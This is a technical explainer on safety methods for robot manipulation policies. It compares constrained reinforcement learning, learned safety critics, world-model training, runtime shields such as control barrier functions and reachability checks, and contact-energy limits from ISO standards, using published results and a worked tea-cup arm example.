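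The researchers set the cost limit at 20% of the cost of a policy tuned only for task success. That comes to about 2.3 violations per run for finding an object and about 8.7 for fetching one. The results compare four kinds of training, with cost as the average number of violations in a run of up to 600 steps:

| Training | Find: success | Find: cost | Pick up: success | Pick up: cost | Fetch: success | Fetch: cost |
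|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43.0% | 13.5 | 86.0% | 10.3 | 14.0% | 14.0 |
| Tuned for success | 82.2% | 12.4 | 91.2% | 7.1 | 60.5% | 43.4 |
| Tuned with a fixed penalty on cost | 75.0% | 4.8 | 91.8% | 7.5 | 45.0% | 18.2 |
| Tuned with a cost limit | 86.5% | 1.9 | 92.8% | 0.4 | 63.7% | 8.1 |

The constrained policy's total safety cost over the three tasks was 84% lower than that of the policy tuned for success, and it succeeded slightly more often on each task. On fetching, tuning for success alone had tripled violations. But the constrained policy still committed about eight violations per fetch, because the limit allowed them.

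The safety gains depended heavily on the hazards in the training scenes. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the training in plain one-room scenes without hazards, the safety-violation score for finding an object was 5.0 instead of 1.9, slightly worse than with the fixed penalty. In their tests on tasks that none of the policies could complete, the policy tuned for success averaged 72 violations per run, mostly from repeated collisions, while the constrained policy averaged 2.2 and often stopped after a short search.

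These figures all come from simulation. The researchers also ran a constrained policy on a real two-armed robot. They describe its obstacle avoidance as effective but give no violation counts.

### What a limit on average cost leaves open

The training objective limits only average cost, so it still allows a few very bad runs, but the constrained policy avoided them. In an analysis of individual test runs, none of its runs had more than ten violations, and the worst run of the policy tuned for success had about 35 times the cost of the worst constrained run.

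The limit also applies only to training conditions. When Zhang and colleagues changed the wall and floor colours, the cost of fetching rose to 15.3, well above the limit of about 8.7. (They give the cost before the change as 8.084 in one place and 8.984 in another.) A different version of the Lagrangian method exceeded the limit for the finding task even in ordinary tests, with a cost of 3.3.

Adding the five hazards into a single cost also lets a policy satisfy the limit by eliminating frequent bumps while a rarer and more serious hazard gets worse. Corner and blind-spot collisions made up 96% of the cost of the policy tuned for success, so they largely determined the penalty. The constrained policy had far fewer of both, but it touched dangerous equipment more often, at 0.065 times per run compared with 0.020. Both rates are low, and the difference could be chance. A separate limit for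 each hazard would prevent such a trade-off. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their costs ignore severity and suggest weighting them in future.

The cost must also measure the relevant hazard. A cost based on the gripper's distance from a hand does not penalise spilling tea on the papers. To test whether their policy had learned to be cautious more generally, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 propose five further kinds of unsafe behaviour, including collisions with doors and walls. The constrained policy's cost on these was 0.5, compared with 11.1 for the policy tuned for success. However, the original five rules already covered at least 95% of the violations of each new kind, so the test provides little evidence about hazards that those rules miss.

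Rare accidents are the hardest to constrain. Suppose the cup arm scalds someone in one run in 10,000, the limit is one in a million, and each update of the penalty weight uses 1,000 runs. About nine updates in ten then contain no accident, and the weight falls slightly after each of them. With Zhang and colleagues' step size of 0.035, the weight rises by an average of 0.0000035 per update, so it would take about 290 million runs to reach one. A larger step size would speed this up but make the weight jump after every accident.

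Engineers can get more information from each run by penalising near misses as well as burns, as the 20-centimetre rule does. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) adds to the penalty a learned estimate of the probability that the robot will soon enter an unsafe state. The policy then receives a penalty before anything goes wrong, and the extra penalty also acts as a safety margin.

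### Keeping to the limit during training

In the worked example, the cup arm exceeded its limit in all three rounds. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) calls such violations during training a major drawback of the Lagrangian method, which ensures safety only once training has converged. In the SafeVLA experiment on finding objects, the cost usually dropped below the limit within about the first million of 15 million training steps. The early violations harmed nobody because they happened in a simulator, but they could hurt someone if the arm were learning beside a person.

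Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit. It calculates a new price from scratch at each update and restricts how far the update can move the policy. Before each update, it predicts the new policy's cost from runs of the current one:

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \approx J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]$$

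The cost advantage $A_C(s,a)$ is the extra future cost of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ compared with what the current policy would do on average. The expectation uses the new policy's actions but the situations the current policy visits, so the prediction is less accurate the more the update changes which situations the robot encounters.

Achiam and colleagues prove how large the error can be. If the average KL divergence between the new policy and the previous one is at most $\delta$, then

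$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of the new policy's largest expected cost advantage in any situation. For $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the added slack is

$$\frac{0.1414 \times 0.99}{0.0001}\,\epsilon \approx 1{,}400\,\epsilon$$

The denominator accounts for most of this. A discount of 0.99 corresponds to looking about 100 steps ahead, and the bound allows for the possibility that a change at any step leads the robot into higher-cost situations for the rest of that period. If the cost per step is at most one unit, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless $\epsilon$ is below about 0.07. Reducing the slack to $\epsilon$ would require a KL limit of about five billionths of a nat per update.

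CPO's KL limit restricts how far each new policy can move from the previous one, so it doesn't keep the robot close to the demonstrations. Like the KL term in *PAC-Bayes Control*, it limits how far the measured cost can be from the true cost. Because CPO measures the cost again before every update, this gap doesn't accumulate over training.

In practice, CPO did much better than its worst case. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in a circle without leaving a safe area, or to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept safety violations near the allowed limit throughout, while a Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot it. The Lagrangian method kept a four-legged robot roughly within its limit until the robot learned to run, when violations rose faster than the method could raise the penalty. Fixed penalties were worse on the same task. With a penalty weight of 1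 the robot largely ignored the safe area, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

### Learning whether a safe continuation exists

A count of violations stays at zero until the first one, when it may be too late to act. Suppose the cup arm's gripper is 25 centimetres from a hand and moving straight towards it at one metre per second. It needs ten centimetres to stop, so it will cross the 20-centimetre line whatever the policy commands next.

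Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, train a second network, called a safety critic, to recognise such situations. They use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory. It starts from a safety margin $\ell(s)$, which is positive in safe situations and negative during a violation. The value of a situation is the worst margin that the best possible policy would encounter from there:

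$$V(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{t \ge 0}\; \gamma^t\, \ell(s_t)$$

If the margin is the distance to the hand minus 20 centimetres, the gripper's current margin is 5 centimetres. But its value, ignoring the discount, is −5, because even with full braking it would stop 15 centimetres from the hand. If it were 35 centimetres away at the same speed, the value would be +5.

The critic learns a version of this value for each action, without a physical model of the robot, from the rule

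$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]\Big\}$$

where $s'$ is the next situation. The minimum carries a future violation backwards in time, so that the actions leading up to it also get low values.

During tuning, the critic switches the policy between two objectives. Where the critic rates the policy's intended action as safe, the policy trains on task reward alone. Otherwise, it trains only to choose actions with a higher safety value. An adjustable weight, updated like a Lagrange multiplier, sets the strength of this recovery training. In the Lagrangian method, by contrast, the safety penalty applies everywhere.

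One of the tests, Franka-Reach, used a simulated arm that had to reach a target without touching an upright cylinder. Success required reaching the target with no violation. Each policy had 200 test runs:

| Training | Average cost | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 45.0 | 10% |
| SafeVLA | 13.4 | 34% |
| VisionCBF | 6.8 | 29% |
| ShieldVLA | 3.5 | 45% |

VisionCBF uses a control barrier function, a method the next section explains. ShieldVLA cut the cost by 74% compared with SafeVLA and succeeded more often, but 55% of its runs still missed the target or broke the constraint. Its average cost was above the budget of 2.0 that Tayal and Nambi set for training on this task, although the test may count cost slightly differently. It is unclear what one unit of cost represents, because they describe runs as ending at the first contact with the cylinder, yet average costs reach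 45.

To find out how much the switching contributes, Tayal and Nambi kept the critic but used it as an ordinary penalty in every situation. They did this on a navigation task with a simulated wheeled robot, not on Franka-Reach:

| Training | Average cost | Success |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 14.6 | 34% |
| Critic as a penalty | 7.8 | 33% |
| Critic as a switch | 6.9 | 54% |

The penalty alone produced most of the reduction in cost. Switching mainly improved success, which fits its purpose of leaving the reward unchanged in safe situations.

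The critic's training signal is weak. Nobody labels individual camera images as safe or unsafe, so a vision-language model rates each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. A formula fitted to one safe-or-unsafe label per run then converts the ratings into a margin. On images from simulated homes, the ratings ranked an unsafe image as more dangerous than a safe one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Replacing the ratings with a simple signal for collisions reduced the cost on Franka-Reach from 3.5 to 1.2, but success fell from 45% to 25%.

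*ShieldVLA* reports zero cost on a simple driving task in its text, but 1.3 in its main results table. The zero may refer to a separate test on that task, in which the cost fell from 4.24 to 0.08 as the researchers made the switch more cautious.

ShieldVLA's critic shapes the policy during training, but nothing checks the policy's commands at runtime. *VLSA* (2025) criticises training-based methods such as SafeVLA for this, arguing that they leave the robot's behaviour dependent on a model's probabilistic outputs, with no explicit mechanism to enforce a boundary during operation. Tayal and Nambi describe their safety claims as empirical and note that all their tests were in simulators. They also point out that the critic can learn the boundary of the safe region only where the robot goes in training, which makes very rare hazards hard to handle.

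### Practising collisions in a world model

Collecting examples of safety violations on a real robot means having accidents. *SafeDojo* (2026) avoids this by training the policy inside a world model, a network that predicts the video a sequence of actions would produce. Its developers trained the world model on 1,500 simulated runs for each group of tasks, and half of those runs contained collisions. For the real robot, they added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task.

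In each round of tuning, the policy generates 16 action sequences from the same starting image, and the world model predicts the frames each would produce. One network scores task progress in those frames, and another estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. A sequence's risk score is the average probability over its 16 riskiest steps, so a long safe stretch doesn't average out a dangerous moment. A Lagrange multiplier then weights the risk score against the progress score, with a limit of 0.2 on risk.

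The researchers compared methods on 16 simulated tabletop tasks, each with an obstacle near the target object. All of them started from the same policy, which had learned only from collision-free demonstrations. Averaging the results for the individual tasks gives:

| Training | Task success | Success without a collision | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of collision-free demonstrations | 52.1% | 39.0% | 63.9% |
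| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 72.8% |

The imitation policy hit the obstacle in 36% of its runs, although no demonstration contained a collision. Constrained training reduced that to 27–29%, a much smaller improvement than in the simulated homes. SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA came mostly from completing more tasks. When the researchers moved the obstacles without retraining, the two had nearly the same rate of safe successes (49.6% and 49.5%), and SafeDojo collided slightly more often.

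On real arms, the difference was larger. In 50 trials per method, ten on each of five tasks, SafeDojo succeeded in 38 and avoided collisions in 35 of those. WoVR, which also trains in a world model but without a safety constraint, succeeded in 33 but avoided collisions in only 11 of those. The two methods differ in other ways and the number of trials is small, but the comparison is still good evidence that a policy tuned only for success will often collide with something even when it completes the task.

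The self-adjusting weight on the safety cost still needed careful tuning. On one simulated task, a starting weight of 0.2 led to safe success in 58% of runs, compared with 38% at 0.1 and 26% at 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, and with the step size and limit used, the weight can fall by at most 0.01 per update. Falling from 0.6 to 0.2 would therefore take at least 40 updates, even if the predicted cost were zero throughout.

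At the end of training, the world model predicted an average cost of 0.10, half the permitted amount, but *SafeDojo* cautions that this does not establish that the deployed robot meets the original constraint. The predictions can drift over long sequences, and the cost measures contact but not its force.

SafeDojo's objective also includes a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy, but the researchers set its weight to zero in their experiments. SafeVLA's objective has no such penalty. So neither experiment tests the combination in the neighbouring cup example, where a cost limit removes a known hazard and a divergence penalty discourages unfamiliar behaviour that the cost does not cover.

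## What can a runtime shield guarantee?

Constrained training lowers the average number of violations, but the finished policy can still send a dangerous command that the robot will carry out. A runtime shield, or safety filter, checks each command before it reaches the motors. Its guarantee doesn't depend on the source of the command, so the same proof covers the imitation policy, a tuned policy at any divergence from it, and a policy that outputs random numbers.

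A shield lets a command through only if the robot will still have a safe fallback afterwards, such as braking to a stop. Blocking only the commands that immediately break a constraint would often be too late, because a moving gripper needs distance to stop. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a shield into a fallback policy, a monitor that checks each proposed command, and a rule for replacing commands that fail the check. If a fallback exists at the start and every permitted command preserves one, a fallback exists at every later step. Shields differ mainly in how they establish that a fallback exists.

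### A speed limit that falls with distance

A control barrier function $h$ is a number calculated from the state of the robot and its surroundings. It is zero or positive when they are safe and negative when they are not. The shield keeps it from going negative by requiring

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant that the engineers choose.

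Suppose the cup arm's gripper must stay at least 10 centimetres from a hand, so that $h$ is the distance minus 0.1 metres. If the hand is still and 30 centimetres away, $h$ is 0.2 metres. With $\alpha = 2$ per second, $h$ may fall no faster than 0.4 metres per second, so the gripper can approach no faster than that. The limit drops to 0.2 metres per second at 20 centimetres and to zero at 10 centimetres.

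The shield then picks the permitted command closest to the policy's own:

$$\min_{u}\; \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(u) \ge -\alpha h$$

If the policy commands 0.8 metres per second towards the hand and 0.6 sideways, the shield cuts the speed towards the hand to 0.4 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. For most robots the constraint is linear in the command, so a computer can find the corrected command in milliseconds.

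The theorem behind this is that if $h$ starts at or above zero and the controller satisfies the inequality at every moment, $h$ never becomes negative. To leave the safe region, the robot would have to cross its boundary, where $h$ is zero and the inequality therefore keeps $h$ from decreasing. The theorem also requires some technical conditions, including that the controller vary smoothly with the state.

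The theorem holds only if the motors can always execute a command that satisfies the inequality. The arm that users had sped up to 1.83 metres per second needs about 33 centimetres to stop. With $\alpha = 10$, which several shields for robot arms use, the speed cap first affects this arm when only 18 centimetres of margain remain, too late for it to stop. With $\alpha = 2$, the cap takes effect at 92 centimetres. Engineers can build braking limits into $h$, but Wang and colleagues note that this complicates the design and that there is no universal method for finding a valid $h$.

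The theorem also assumes continuous checking. If the cup arm receives ten commands a second and $\alpha$ is 10, a gripper moving at the maximum permitted speed uses up its entire margin by the next check.

People cause a deeper difficulty. If the hand 30 centimetres away starts moving towards the gripper at 1 metre per second, the gripper has to retreat at 0.6 metres per second. Robust versions of the method require the inequality to hold for every disturbance within a stated range. Suppose the hand might move at up to 1.6 metres per second and the sensors might misplace it by 3 centimetres. At a distance of $d$ metres, the permitted approach speed is then

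$$2(d - 0.13) - 1.6$$

which is negative whenever the hand is closer than 93 centimetres. The arm would have to back away from a person who was sitting still. Since a hand can outrun an arm bolted to a table, no controller can guarantee the 10 centimetres at all. A provable rule has to concern something the robot controls, such as its own speed when a hand arrives.

### Planning the way out

A predictive filter searches for a backup plan at every step and treats the situation as safe if it finds one, so it needs no formula for $h$.

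Suppose the cup arm moves at 1 metre per second towards a still hand, under the same 10-centimetre rule. At 35 centimetres, the policy's next command would bring the gripper to 25 centimetres after a tenth of a second. Full braking from there would take 10 centimetres and stop it at 15, so the filter allows the command and stores the braking plan. At 25 centimetres, another such command would bring the gripper to 15 centimetres, and braking would stop it at 5. The filter rejects that command and executes the stored plan, so the gripper stops 15 centimetres from the hand.

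A runtime shield guarantees that a robot that starts with a verified backup plan always has one. This holds if the robot moves as its model predicts, to within a stated error, its surroundings stay within the predicted range, and it can safely remain in the state where the plan ends.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three filters of this kind by the set of situations in which each leaves the policy's command unchanged. A filter with a larger set interrupts the policy less often and gives the same kind of guarantee. A backup can depend on the camera or detector that has just failed. For robots that need learned perception to do their task, *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) presents a method that adjusts the normal plan so that a safe fallback remains available if that perception fails.

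Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which ShieldVLA's critic approximates, computes in advance every state from which the robot can stay safe. This gives the largest possible safe region, so a filter based on it can let the policy act unchanged until the robot reaches the region's edge. Wang and colleagues show such a region for a simulated car with five state variables. A grid with 50 points per variable would have about 300 million points for that car and about $6 \times 10^{23}$ for an arm described by seven joint angles and seven joint speeds, so engineers use learned approximations for systems as large as the arm.

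### Everywhere a hand could be

No model reliably predicts how people move, so a shield can instead check every position a person could reach. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) uses this check to stop an arm completely before a person comes within its range. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method into a system called SARA shield.

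In each control cycle, the shield takes the next short piece of the intended movement and adds a braking manoeuvre to the end. It then calculates the space that each part of the arm and each part of the person's body could occupy during that time. If the arm's space doesn't overlap the person's, the robot executes the intended piece; otherwise, it executes the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

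The cup arm brakes from 1 metre per second in 0.2 seconds and 10 centimetres. Suppose its sensors lag by 0.05 seconds and may be wrong by 2 centimetres. Suppose also that hands move no faster than 1.6 metres per second, the limit Thumm and colleagues take from a machinery standard. If the shield checks ten times a second, the hand can move 56 centimetres in the 0.35 seconds before the arm stops, while the gripper moves 20. With the 2-centimetre sensor error added, the arm can keep its speed only while the hand is more than 78 centimetres away. In tests on a real arm, SARA shield checked about 167 times a second, a rate that would reduce this distance to 54 centimetres.

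Stated as a theorem, the robot is at a complete stop before any part of a person can touch it, provided that

- the sensors locate the person within the stated error and delay
- no part of the body approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second
- the robot follows its intended and braking movements within a stated error
- the robot starts in a safe state.

A startled person can move a hand faster than the theorem assumes, and then the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also permits contact with a robot that has already stopped, because the arm can't always move out of the hand's way.

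### Shields for vision-language-action models

The proofs assume the hazard's position is known, but a VLA model receives images. *VLSA* describes AEGIS, a shield that uses several other models to locate the hazard. A vision-language model takes the instruction and one image and identifies the most dangerous obstacle. A detector finds that object, and depth cameras supply its shape, which the software encloses in an ellipsoid. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper. A control barrier function then keeps the two ellipsoids apart, adding about 0.4 milliseconds per command.

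The theorem in *VLSA* states that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the system has identified the hazard correctly and the ellipsoids representing the gripper and obstacle fully enclose them. The tests used 1,600 simulated tabletop runs with obstacles near the target or in the robot's path. With control of both position and rotation, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free runs from 17.1% to 68.9%, and task success from 57.8% to 67.5%. Success rose partly because the unshielded arm had knocked over obstacles that sometimes hid the target. *VLSA* attributes the remaining collisions to misidentified obstacles, errors in locating them and underestimates of their size, and notes that the shield does not protect the rest of the arm.

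AEGIS locates the obstacle only once, at the start, because the vision-language model is too slow to run continuously. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that gets information faster by reading one of the VLA model's own attention heads, components that weigh which parts of the input matter for the output. In π0.5, one head reliably concentrates on the object the robot is about to approach. At each step, the filter uses that head to identify the target, treats all other tracked objects as obstacles and updates their positions. If the head doesn't clearly favour one object, the filter treats them all as obstacles. If the filter finds no safe command, it stops the arm.

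All of this takes 49 milliseconds per step, just inside the 50 available. When obstacles moved, the robot collided in 27% of runs with the filter, averaged over four groups of tasks, compared with 71% with a version that fixed one obstacle's position at the start. With static obstacles, the filter did slightly worse than that version (collisions in 27% of runs against 21%), which had perfect information about the obstacle at the start. Park and colleagues simplified the separation condition between ellipsoids, so they describe their function as a practical safety margin instead of a formal certificate.

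*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends the AEGIS approach to the wrist and forearm and tracks the hazard as it moves. Agarwal specifies that the safety proof assumes a fixed hazard, exact geometry and continuous control, while the real system estimates the geometry, updates it periodically and holds each command until the next. If no safe command exists, the shield has no fallback, and the software executes the policy's original command. On a real arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 shielded runs and 11 of 16 unshielded ones.

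*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding. The software builds a three-dimensional map of occupied space from depth sensors, then solves an equation on that map to get a barrier function that is zero on every surface and positive in free space. Nobody has to name the obstacles, but objects that the robot must touch still need to be identified and removed from the map. Collisions occurred in 8.8% of runs when the shield covered the held object and in 23.3% when it did not.

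| Shield | Obstacles | Collisions without → with shield | Task success without → with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VLSA* | Static | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Park and colleagues | Moving | 76% → 27% | 69% → 69% |
| Agarwal | Mostly moving | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Static | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |

All four tests used π0.5 and versions of the same simulated benchmark, but they counted collisions differently, so the rows are not directly comparable. The shields greatly reduced collisions, but none came close to the zero that its theorem guarantees under ideal conditions.

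Perception explains only part of this. In one of Agarwal's tests, the shielded robot collided in 22.4% of runs when the shield used its own perception and in 18.4% when the simulator supplied the hazard's exact shape and motion. Most of the collisions must therefore have other causes, such as the unguarded elbow, the approximate model of how the arm's links move, or the unfiltered commands. The test also counted any disturbance of more than a millimetre as a collision, so some were very slight.

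### Spills and other hazards without a formula

The distance between a gripper and a hand is easy to calculate, but nobody has a comparable formula for how close a full cup is to spilling. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses examples instead of a formula.

The latent safety filter compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and a world model predicts how that state changes with each action. A classifier learns from labelled images which latent states show a failure, such as sweets scattered on the table. The software then works backwards through the world model's predictions, as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, to find states in which the sweets haven't spilled yet but no action can prevent the spill. Just before the robot reaches such a state, a learned safety policy takes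 over.

The filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with an imitation policy. On a real arm, people steering the robot could grasp and lift an open bag of sweets while the filter corrected movements that would have spilled the sweets. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user define the hazard during operation by supplying an image of it. For the cup arm, this might be a photograph of tea on the papers.

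The guarantee is weaker because every part of it is learned. Nakamura and colleagues state that even a perfect solution could guarantee safety only within the situations covered by the training data of the world model and the classifier. In unfamiliar situations the world model can predict outcomes that would not happen, a weakness that *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) and *When World Models Lie* (2026) both address. The training data also need examples of the failure, so someone has to spill something first, preferably a harmless liquid such as cold water.

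World models that predict several possible futures leave another gap in the guarantee, because the standard calculation averages over those futures. Suppose the classifier gives +1 to a dry table and −1 to a spill, and the best available action leads to a spill one time in ten. The average is +0.8, so the filter would count the situation as safe. Nakamura and colleagues point out that engineers could use the worst of several predictions instead. Even then, the filter would cover only the futures the model generates, whereas a barrier function with a stated error bound covers every case within that bound.

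### How hard a robot may touch someone

A rule against all contact is impractical for many useful tasks because people and robots work so close together. ISO/TS 15066 describes two approaches. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot stops before a person can reach it. Under power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person while moving, as long as the contact stays below limits for pain and injury.

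SARA shield combines them. When its reachability check finds that contact is possible, the robot slows until its kinetic energy is below the limit for the body part it could hit. Thumm and colleagues take the limits for blunt surfaces from the final draft of the standard ISO 10218-2 and the limits for sharp surfaces mostly from injury studies. The speeds in the table follow from $E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, using the effective mass of about 4.3 kilograms that they calculated for their arm in one test.

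| Contact | Energy limit | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt surface against the chest | 1.6 J | 0.87 m/s |
| Blunt surface against a hand | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Sharp edge against a hand that is free to move | 0.375 J | 0.42 m/s |
| Blunt surface against the face | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |
| Sharp edge against a trapped hand | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s |

A trapped hand can't move away, so the shield also checks whether the arm could pin part of the body against the table or another part of the robot. One of Thumm and colleagues' criticisms of the draft standard is that it treats any contact at up to 0.25 metres per second as safe. The figures support this criticism, because at that speed this arm would exceed the limits for a face and for a hand trapped by an edge.

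Allowing gentle contact made the robot much more productive. In simulations based on recorded human movements, an arm that stopped whenever anyone was within 1.17 metres of its base completed 6.8% of the movement it would have made without a shield. Stopping at the last possible moment raised this to 59.2%, and SARA shield reached 92.6%. On the real arm, the measured contact forces for four tool shapes and five body parts all stayed within their limits.

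This guarantee also assumes that the person doesn't move into the contact. If a hand travelling at 1 metre per second meets a gripper travelling at 0.48 metres per second, the collision has about 9.5 times the energy that the shield allowed for. The energy limits also apply only to the first half-second of contact. To ensure that an arm doesn't keep pressing on a trapped hand, the researchers added a separate reaction, triggered by a force sensor, that responded within 100 milliseconds.

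### What certifiers accept

Certifiers assess a safety function, which has a defined trigger and response and a required reliability. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates the contact rules from ISO/TS 15066. Robot makers design many safety functions, such as a protective stop, to meet performance level d of ISO 13849-1, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years) of continuous operation. A safety-rated laser scanner that triggers a stop fits this scheme well.

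No rating of this kind is reported for any of the four VLA shields, and their detectors would make one hard to obtain. In one of Agarwal's tests, the naming model chose the wrong object in 6 of 624 runs, and the shield guarded that object instead. Thumm and colleagues describe SARA shield as certifiable because its proof accounts for delays and measurement errors, but their tests relied on a motion-tracking system. Google DeepMind also warns that its own person detection isn't a guaranteed safety-rated system.

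Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 is due to replace the EU's Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning. A shield made of fixed equations and a conventional scanner falls outside that category, even if the robot's policy is a neural network. A latent safety filter may fall inside it, although it is arguable whether the wording covers networks that stop learning before installation.

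This favours a design that *Physical AI* also describes, in which a separate mechanism confines a general-purpose policy to a narrower operating range that engineers have validated. They can then retune the policy without proving the shield's theorem again, as long as the robot, its sensors and its tools stay the same. They would still need to reassess hazards the theorem doesn't cover.

### Missed hands, full cups and blocked tasks

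A shield can't react to a hand that its sensors miss, and even small errors in position can make it much less effective. When Agarwal moved the hazard 5 centimetres from the position the shield had recorded, the shield lost nearly three-quarters of its benefit. Wilkinson and colleagues found that even noiseless simulated sensors couldn't prevent collisions with obstacles outside every camera's view, or with a held object that slipped in the gripper.

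A shield also does not protect against hazards it was not given. AEGIS guards against one obstacle per run, so if it selects the teapot, a hand beside it has no protection. Park and colleagues trained their tracker to find objects that a robot can manipulate, which presumably excludes hands. The energy limits in ISO 10218 concern impact and pressure, so a gripper that nudges someone's wrist at 0.4 metres per second can meet them even while pouring tea over the person's arm.

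Stopping can itself be dangerous. When the cup arm brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the surface of the tea tilts by about 27 degrees. In a cup 8 centimetres wide, the tea rises 2 centimetres at the rim even without sloshing. A cup filled to within 2 centimetres of the rim will therefore spill, and the tea could scald the hand that the emergency stop was protecting from the gripper. A walking robot may fall if its motors stop, and an arm that freezes while pinning a hand keeps it pinned. In these cases the fallback has to be a movement, such as a retreat or a gentler stop that begins earlier, and the proof has to cover that movement too.

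The last common failure is that the robot avoids the hazard but does not complete its task. With Agarwal's shield on static obstacles, the share of runs that ended this way rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. In one group of Wilkinson and colleagues' tasks, success fell from 49.5% to 39%. Sometimes the policy kept trying to pick up an object that the filter prevented it from touching, and sometimes the only safe route required more planning than the policy could do. A barrier function changes one command at a time and does not plan a route around an obstacle. If the person rests a hand beside the rack, the cup arm may hover there indefinitely because the shield cancels each command to move forward.

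A correction that avoids a collision can still cause the robot to fail its task later. *VLSA* describes arms that cleared an obstacle by rising higher than they had in most of their training data, then behaved erratically and never got back to the task. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) identifies the same side effect, in which the shield's corrections move the robot away from its demonstrated behaviour.

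## What happens when a shield pushes the robot away from demonstrated behaviour?

After a shield steers the cup arm around a hand, the policy may have to continue from a position it has no data for, and the cup may never reach the rack. *Intervention-Robust VLA* tested this on a real arm, with an obstacle blocking the direct route to the goal in every run. Policies trained on ordinary demonstrations hit the obstacle every time. With a control barrier function, they never hit it, but they put a sponge in a basket or closed a drawer in only 5% to 40% of runs.

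A shield has little to correct when the policy already avoids the hazard. Nakamura and colleagues saw no unnecessary interventions when they ran their latent safety filter with a strong imitation policy for handling a bag of sweets.

### Slowing down without leaving the path

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) presents path-consistent safety filtering (PACS), which can slow or stop the robot arm but keeps it on the path the policy chose.

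The policy outputs a chunk of small changes in joint angles. The software adds these up into waypoints and calculates the fastest smooth movement through all of them within the joints' limits. The shield runs a reachability check like SARA shield's up to 1,000 times a second. If the check fails, the arm brakes along the same path. When the person moves away, the arm continues from where it stopped.

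The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so its input is much the same whether the arm has stopped halfway or is passing through that point at full speed.

Römer and colleagues tested PACS on a real arm with two kinds of imitation policy, a diffusion policy and a small VLA model called SmolVLA. Each row of the table covers 30 runs per condition:

| Task | Policy | Time steps in violation without shield | Success without shield | Success with PACS |
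|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks beside a person | Diffusion | 67% | 77% | 80% |
| Taking a block from a hand | Diffusion | 32% | 100% | 97% |
| Taking a block from a hand | SmolVLA | 41% | 77% | 80% |
| Putting a fork in a mouth | Diffusion | 85% | 63% | 63% |

On average, the unshielded policies broke the safety condition in 56% of time steps, and they never completed a run without breaking it. With PACS there were no measured violations, and 80% of runs succeeded.

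A violation here means that contact was possible while the arm was moving with more energy than the task allowed, whether or not it hit anyone. For sorting, the arm had to be still whenever contact was possible. For feeding, the limit was 0.001 joules, based on injury to the eye. To meet it, an arm with the 4.3-kilogram effective mass from the earlier example would have to move at about 2 centimetres per second or slower. Nobody had trained the policies to respect such limits, so their high violation rates are unsurprising. PACS enforces the same condition that the tests measured, so its lack of violations mainly confirms that the filter worked in real time. The measured feeding runs used a printed face with a hole for the mouth.

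On the sorting task, the policy succeeded in 80% of runs with PACS and 43% with a control barrier function. The recorded paths show the barrier function pushing the gripper out of the region that the demonstrations covered. The policy often failed to recover, and when it did recover, it usually took a few seconds.

The gap was larger in simulation, where a ball moved across the table during three tasks. Average success was 4% with the barrier function and 69% with PACS. When the researchers left the PACS software running but disabled the braking, success was 70%, so the braking barely reduced it. The same policy reached 91% with its usual controller, which suggests that converting its commands into joint movements lowered success more than the braking did.

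Waiting helps only if the hazard goes away. If someone leaves a teapot on the route, PACS stops the cup arm and keeps it stopped unless the policy happens to choose another path when it plans again. Römer and colleagues leave static obstacles to future work.

### Certifying several chunks and choosing one

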